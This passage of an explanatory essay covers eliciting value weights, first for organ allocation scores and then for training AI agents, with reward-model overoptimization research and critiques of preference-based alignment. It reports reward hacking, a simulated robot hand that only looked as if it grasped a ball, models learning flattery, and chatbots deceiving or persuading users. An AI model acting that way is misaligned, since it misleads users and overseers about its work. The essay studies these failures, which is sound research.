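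An average can also hide disagreement. When participants in the lung exercise compared urgency with survival after the transplant, patients and hospital professionals gave extreme answers in both directions, but the averages were moderate. If half of a group answers 9 in favour of urgency and half answers 9 in favour of survival, the geometric mean is 1, the same as if everyone had called them equally important. A committee should respond differently to those two groups, because many members of the divided group will think the policy is badly wrong.

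### Means or ends

Before any of the new scores took effect, the economist Alvin Roth, who helped design kidney exchanges, raised the main objection to asking about patients. In *Deceased organ allocation in the U.S., moving towards a more continuous system* (2021), Roth worried that AHP collects opinions about attributes without accounting for how the weights would affect transplant results or how they might change the incentives for diagnosis and treatment. Roth therefore expected allocation rules to stay "in motion for the foreseeable future".

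The history of the lung score fits that prediction. Participants gave distance a low weight, and they had no way to learn from the exercise how far lungs would then travel or how often hospitals would depart from the list. The white paper accepts part of Roth's point, noting that starting from the desired outcomes makes sense when the results of a set of weights are hard to foresee.

Outcome questions don't solve the problem of incentives, though. Zilberstein and colleagues' simulation replays historical patients, who can't respond to new rules. If a score rewards urgency, doctors have a reason to make their patients look more urgent. One participant in the kidney exercise opposed using urgency because it was "very prone to gaming".

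The two kinds of question can also give very different impressions of what people want. Good prospects after the transplant got about 6% of the weight in the heart exercise, while life years gained got 37% in Zilberstein and colleagues' study. The samples and attributes differed. Life years gained measures the benefit over staying on the waiting list, so an urgent patient can score highly on it, and urgency was the public's top priority. But a committee that looked only at the 6% might conclude that the public cares little about how long recipients live.

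There is also a good case for asking about patients, because some moral reasons concern what a particular person is owed, and a list of outcomes can easily omit those reasons. Living donors who took part in the kidney exercise said that the system had promised them priority if they ever needed a kidney, and one called lowering it "acting in bad faith". Others supported the priority because it encourages donation, which is an argument about outcomes. In the heart exercise, children and living donors together received 38% of the weight, but neither appears among Zilberstein and colleagues' six outcomes, and their simulation covers only adults. A designer who asks about outcomes therefore still has to decide which ones to include.

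Patients may also find a points score easier to accept than a neural network, because they can see which attributes put someone else ahead of them. Questions about patients are also easier to answer than questions about six national statistics, some with values far from current reality. In the example above, one-year survival without a transplant was 53.5% in one system and 67.4% in the other, but it was above 87% under every simulated policy.

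A designer could use each kind of question to check the other. After optimizing a policy for the outcomes people prefer, the designer could show them how it would rank pairs of patients. If most people objected whenever a past donor ranked lower, the designer would need to add an entry to the list of outcomes. If they objected to a ranking but accepted it after learning how many deaths it prevented, their first answers about patients would have been a poor guide to what they wanted.

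## What happens when an agent is trained on elicited weights

The organ allocation scores rank patients who are already on a list. An agent trained on elicited weights determines through its actions which situations it will face, and training pushes it towards the ones that score highest. A small error in the weights may therefore be harmful once an agent acts on them, even if it hardly affects predictions of people's choices.

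### How a small error grows

Suppose the drone's designer estimates the penalty for delay at 0.25 points per minute when the ranger's true value is 0.2. One animal then appears to be worth four minutes instead of five. The true and estimated weights lead to different choices only for shortcuts that save between four and five minutes per animal disturbed. If the designer tests the estimated weights on shortcuts whose savings are spread evenly from 0 to 20 minutes per animal, the weights will correctly predict 95% of the answers of a ranger who never makes mistakes. A drone using the estimated weights on the same mix of shortcuts would lose only 0.4% of the benefit it would get with the true weights.

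Suppose the drone works in a valley where every shortcut saves 4.5 minutes and disturbs one animal. Under the estimated weights, each shortcut is worth 4.5 × 0.25 - 1 = +0.125, but its true value is 4.5 × 0.2 - 1 = -0.1. Because the reward is linear, every shortcut adds the same amount, so an agent offered 100 of them will take them all. It will record a gain of 12.5 points while the true reward falls by 10, because it will disturb 100 animals to save 450 minutes, and the ranger would accept only 90 disturbed animals for that saving.

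Choosing among many options causes a second problem, the tendency to pick overestimated ones, as with the predicted life years in heart allocation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the case where true values and errors are independent and follow bell curves:

expected true gain = apparent gain × Var(true value) / (Var(true value) + Var(error))

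If the errors vary as much as the true values, a route that looks 4 points better than average will be only 2 points better on average. This kind of error shrinks the gain, but the true reward still rises on average when the apparent reward does. If more optimization makes the outcome worse, something else must be wrong.

### Over-optimization of reward models

Gao and colleagues measured this effect in language models. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers fitted smaller reward models to most of those labels. They then optimized against the smaller models using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n responses.

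The gold score rose at first, then levelled off and fell, even as the smaller model's score kept rising. Two formulas fit the results:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α - βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α - β log d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy and the original one. The constant α describes the initial gain, and β describes how quickly the reward model becomes a worse guide as the policy moves away. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times its own peak distance. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

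Larger reward models and more comparisons both gave higher gold scores. But with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods such as direct preference optimization, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score.

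Gao and colleagues could not find an equally neat rule for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have since proved a limit on the possible gain:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, σ is the spread of true rewards, and p is the share of all responses relevant to a given request. The proof assumes that true rewards are independent draws from a bell curve. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of m such draws is expected to be about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the average. The gain therefore grows very slowly with more data. Doubling it requires roughly quadrupling log M, which means going from 1,000 comparisons to a trillion.

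The formula also suggests that the allowed KL divergence, K, should grow with the logarithm of M, so ten times as many comparisons would allow about 2.3 more units. Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a gold model with 70 billion parameters. With noise-free labels, the square root of log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the best gold score. For the smallest reward model, log M itself fitted almost as well, so the exact shape remains uncertain. Growth in proportion to M fitted much worse.

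Neither study that used gold models had people label responses. Gao and colleagues point out that their setup therefore leaves out a second source of over-optimization, the gap between what people's labels reward and what those people intend.

### Does held-out accuracy predict a good policy?

Developers usually compare reward models by their accuracy on pairs left out of training. This accuracy is a better guide for some uses of a reward model than for others. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested 113 reward models on picking the one right response out of four, then used each to choose the best of 16 responses to problems in mathematics, programming and other subjects. Scores on the two tasks had a correlation of 0.87.

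Malik and colleagues also trained a language model with 17 of the reward models, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The language model's average score on nine tests started at 54.1. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 raised it to about 60, so higher accuracy made little difference within that range. Some of the most accurate reward models did much worse because they were built from a different base model than the language model was. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary for good results but not sufficient.

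*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains part of the difference. Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. Reinforcement learning also uses the gaps between scores. If all the responses a policy is likely to produce get nearly the same reward, the policy has almost nothing to learn from and improves very slowly, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly.

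To test this, Razin and colleagues treated an existing reward model as the true reward and trained five reward models on its labels. They made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between the true scores without changing their order. The table gives the correlation between properties of these six reward models and the rise in true reward after one pass through the training requests.

| Property of the reward model | Correlation with the rise in true reward |
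|---|---|
| Variance of its scores for the policy's own responses | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the policy's own responses | -0.28 |
| Accuracy on responses from other models | -0.51 |
| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.94 |

The negative correlations partly reflect the sixth reward model, which was perfectly accurate by design but worked poorly for training, so they don't show that accuracy is harmful. When training ran longer, the less accurate reward models stopped helping sooner, and the true reward sometimes fell.

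This result is a problem for weights derived from comparisons because comparisons determine the order of options much better than the gaps between them. A high accuracy score would not show whether those gaps are suitable for training.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four language models with 13 reward models each. They also devised a version of accuracy that doesn't count a mistake if the reward model scores every worse response below the policy's average reward, since training will rarely favour those responses. This version usually predicted the results better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlation with the rise in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

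Some errors in the reward even help training. In one simulation, the best response had a true reward of 1, a mediocre one had 0.8, and all others had -1. If the policy rarely produced the best response at the start, training on the true rewards moved it to the mediocre response, where it stalled. Wrongly giving the mediocre response -1 moved the policy directly to the best one. Shang and colleagues saw something similar when a language model had to follow two instructions at once. When each instruction earned half a point, the model sometimes learned to follow only the one that was easier at the start. Rubric scores also give partial credit, so correct weights on their criteria could cause the same problem.

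A better test may need to examine why a reward model prefers a response. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict. It found that the accuracy of the verdicts predicted the quality of the trained policies poorly, while a score that also checked the reasons had a correlation of 0.947 with policy quality on one dataset. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) instead changes the test questions to cover individual users' preferences, and reports that its benchmark predicts policy quality better than other benchmarks do. Until researchers validate such tests on more training setups, a developer still has to train a policy and look at what it does.

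### Ordinary weights in extreme cases

One criticism of elicited weights is that an optimizer will apply them to cases nobody asked about. Suppose the ranger has only answered questions about delays of up to 30 minutes and up to three animals. The drone then finds a route that saves 260 minutes by flying low over a herd of 50. With the true weights from the original example, the saving adds 52 points and the disturbance subtracts 50, so the drone takes the route. The ranger might consider a stampede far worse than 50 separate disturbances, but the weights don't account for stampedes.

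Gao and colleagues think that failures of this kind cause most of the fall in gold scores. Among ordinary answers, longer ones may usually be better, so the reward model learns to favour length. Training then produces answers much longer than any in the data, at lengths where adding more no longer improves them. More data of the same kind won't fix this. Pukdee and colleagues guarantee correct predictions only for the kinds of pairs in the data, even if the Bradley–Terry model is correct and the data unlimited.

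The usual remedy is to penalise KL divergence from the original policy, which keeps the new policy close to behaviour that people have already judged. This helps, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, although they suspect that this depends on the training settings. KL divergence also measures how unusual the new behaviour is, not how harmful. If the original policy picked a disastrous route once in 1,000 flights, a new policy that always picked it would have a KL divergence of log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. The divergence would be the same if the route were equally rare but harmless.

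The designer could also penalize uncertainty by fitting the weights several times on different samples of the answers and scoring every option by its worst result. If three fits put the delay penalty at 0.15, 0.2 and 0.25, the 4.5-minute shortcut would be worth -0.325, -0.1 and +0.125, and a cautious agent would refuse it. It would also refuse every shortcut that saves less than 6.7 minutes, including some that the ranger would want it to take. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Zhu and colleagues that a policy trained on the best-fitting reward can fail where a pessimistic one succeeds, provided the data covers the right cases. However, comparing the fits will not reveal an error that they all share.

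The designer can also collect more comparisons during training, when the agent has begun to do things that the first comparisons didn't cover. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the same amount of optimization into k rounds, with new comparisons before each, raises the final gold score by βd log k. This estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, which they did not test.

Asking people again works only if they can recognize the error. A ranger who follows the Bradley–Terry model would reject a single 4.5-minute shortcut 52.5% of the time, because it is only 0.1 points worse than the normal route. The designer would need about 1,600 answers to distinguish that rate from chance with reasonable confidence. It would be better to ask whether saving 450 minutes over a season is worth disturbing 100 animals. If the ranger's values add up as the formula assumes, the difference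 is then 10 points, and the ranger would almost certainly say no. Showing people the accumulated results of a policy may reveal errors that are hard to detect in a single decision.

### Rewarding what annotators can see

Fresh comparisons don't help when annotators can't see what is wrong. In an early OpenAI experiment, a simulated robot hand meant to grasp a ball learned only to look as if it were grasping it, which was enough to win people's approval. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) argues that the same thing happens with legal, medical and programming advice. Non-expert annotators judge by fluency, confidence and length, so training rewards answers that seem competent. People also tend to reward agreement more than correction, which teaches models to flatter.

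This problem differs from the unstable judgments that audits find, because annotators may consistently prefer a polished but mistaken answer. Xing's work on hidden differences raises the same concern. Optimization makes the problem worse, because a policy that learns to produce convincing mistakes will show annotators more and more of them.

Kazeev and Phan propose judging advice by its results instead, such as whether the patient recovered or the business survived. That would catch many mistakes that sound convincing, though results can take years and may depend on much besides the advice. A model trained only on outcomes could also learn to deceive people for their own good, since patients may follow a treatment more faithfully if a chatbot exaggerates how well it works. Kazeev and Phan therefore treat honesty as a constraint that no improvement in outcomes can outweigh.

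### Limits and rights

It is hard to express such a constraint as a fixed weight, because enough of something else can always outweigh it. Suppose the drone must never cross a nesting colony, and the designer sets the penalty for crossing at 1,000 points. A route that is sure to cross the colony is then worth taking only if it saves more than 5,000 minutes. But a route with a 1% risk of crossing has an expected penalty of only 10 points, so the drone will take it to save 51 minutes.

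A much larger penalty would make the drone too cautious. At 10 million points, a one-in-10,000 risk would lower the expected score by 1,000 points, and the drone would deliver medicine more than three days late to avoid it. The designer can't find the right penalty from the ranger's choices either, because the fit has no finite solution if the ranger always refuses to cross the colony.

The natural response is a hard constraint, where the agent maximizes its reward only among policies that keep the risk of crossing below a set level. Kazeev and Phan recommend this structure for language models, with competence as the goal and accuracy, honesty and lawfulness as constraints. If no helpful answer satisfies all three, the model can refuse.

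Constraints express limits better than enormous penalties do, but someone still has to decide how strict to make them. Kazeev and Phan concede that absolute honesty would be unworkable, since users would abandon an assistant that refused to write a sales pitch. Their compromise lets the assistant write the pitch but not invent a customer's testimonial. That line is sensible, though others would draw it elsewhere. The drone's designer would have to decide how much risk to the colony is acceptable, and the answer might differ when a patient's life depends on the delivery.

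Some values may be impossible to express as either weights or constraints. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that people sometimes have no rate at which they would trade one value for another. They suggest representing such preferences with an incomplete ranking, which leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. An agent could then ask a person to choose between unranked outcomes instead of acting on a fitted number that reflects no actual preference.

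### Are preferences the right target?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have a more basic objection, which is that satisfying preferences is the wrong goal for AI systems. They criticize four common assumptions:

- People act roughly as if they were maximizing a reward function.
- Rational agents must maximize expected utility.
- An AI system serves one person well by satisfying that person's preferences.
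- It serves many people well by satisfying their combined preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mainly argue that people form preferences from reasons and values, and revise them as their circumstances change. A reward function records the resulting choices but not the reasons for them, so it offers little guidance when the situation changes. They accept reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one value against another. For a general assistant, they propose that everyone affected should negotiate and agree on standards that fit its role.

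*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a different reading of preference data, in which an annotator who picks a response is judging how well it meets certain standards for responses of that kind. The choice may not reflect what the annotator or the eventual user wants. The paper adds that training fixes these judgments as they were when collected, while users and their society continue to change.

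An agent can also change the preferences it is supposed to satisfy. If a chatbot persuades its users to want what it already provides, their satisfaction will rise. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that a goal defined only by expressed preferences cannot distinguish such persuasion from respecting people's choices.

Kazeev and Phan agree that preferences are the wrong target but doubt that negotiation is the solution, because the parties might agree on harmful standards. They would instead set a minimum standard in advance and allow variation above it. This protects against a bad agreement but gives a great deal of power to whoever writes the minimum.

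The objection is much stronger for general assistants than for the drone, because the ranger knows the reserve, has to make the same trade-off every day, and can reasonably be asked for an exchange rate. Standards such as thoroughness and brevity will often conflict, so a designer who adopts role-based standards will still need people to judge which of two responses balances them better. Pairwise comparisons would remain useful for that, but the designer should name the standard in the question instead of asking which response people prefer.

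### Replacing the numbers with domain models

Rigley and colleagues suggest avoiding people's intuitive numbers wherever a field has an established mathematical model. Ecologists and doctors already use such models for difficult decisions, so an agent working in their field could use the model's output as its reward. The researchers tested this with a simulated drone in three settings, each with five 20×20 grids. On each grid, they compared one model-based reward with five attempts at setting the reward by hand, for 90 runs in total.

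| Setting | Model behind the reward | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping aid after a disaster | Formulas that predict deaths, people affected and damage costs | Relieved more total damage than the average hand-set reward on four of five grids, and more per square on three |
| Crossing a game reserve | Equations for populations of predators and prey | Disturbed no wildlife on any grid, while the hand-set rewards often did |
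| Bringing a defibrillator to a patient | A curve for survival against time | Matched the best hand-set reward and beat the average |

Comparing the model-based rewards with the average of the five hand-set rewards favors the model-based ones, because a designer would use the best of the five. In the disaster setting, the best hand-set reward sometimes beat the model-based reward. Rigley and colleagues also scored the disaster and defibrillator policies with the same formulas that supplied the model-based rewards, which gives those rewards a further advantage.

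The game reserve result is the most impressive but a little puzzling, because the hand-set rewards subtracted 10 or 50 points for driving animals away, and every grid had a route that disturbed none. With a larger penalty or better training, the agent might have found such a route. The researchers acknowledge that a single programmer chose all the hand-set values, so we can't tell how typical these failures are.

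#### Value judgments inside the model

Rigley and colleagues do not claim to replace moral philosophy. People still choose the principle, and the model supplies the numbers. But in the disaster setting, the numbers also depend on value judgments. The reward multiplies predicted deaths, people affected and damage costs, on the assumption that all three are equally important. The researchers justify this by pointing out that disasters affect the economy as well as the population, but that doesn't make the three harms equally important.

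Suppose one town expects 10 deaths, 1,000 people affected and $100 million in damage, and another expects five deaths, the same number affected and $210 million in damage. Multiplying the three numbers gives the second town the larger product, and so the greater claim to aid, although it expects half as many deaths. In the first town, one more death counts as much as another $10 million in damage. If that town expected 100 deaths instead of 10, one more would count as much as only $1 million. Few people would knowingly choose a rule under which each life counts for less where more people are dying, although multiplication does ensure that a change of units cannot alter the ranking of the towns.

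The researchers still made other choices by hand. They gave the drone 50 points for reaching its destination in all three settings. In the disaster and defibrillator settings, they also shifted the rewards below zero so that the drone would not circle around valuable squares. This shift sets the penalty for each extra square on the route, and so affects how far the drone will go to help someone.

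Like elicited weights, an established model can fail outside the cases it was built for. The formula for disaster deaths starts from a constant of about 976 and adjusts it for a place's wealth, area and population, so it would predict about 976 deaths in a square with no people, economy or area.

Domain models are most useful for questions of fact. In the defibrillator setting, the curve has a patient's chance of survival falling from 55% to 37% between the first and second minute, but by less than one percentage point between the ninth and tenth. A fixed penalty per minute can't represent that, and a ranger who had to say how many minutes one animal is worth would be guessing how delay affects survival. The designer could use the curve to turn minutes into chances of survival, and then ask the ranger what improvement in a patient's chances would justify disturbing a herd.
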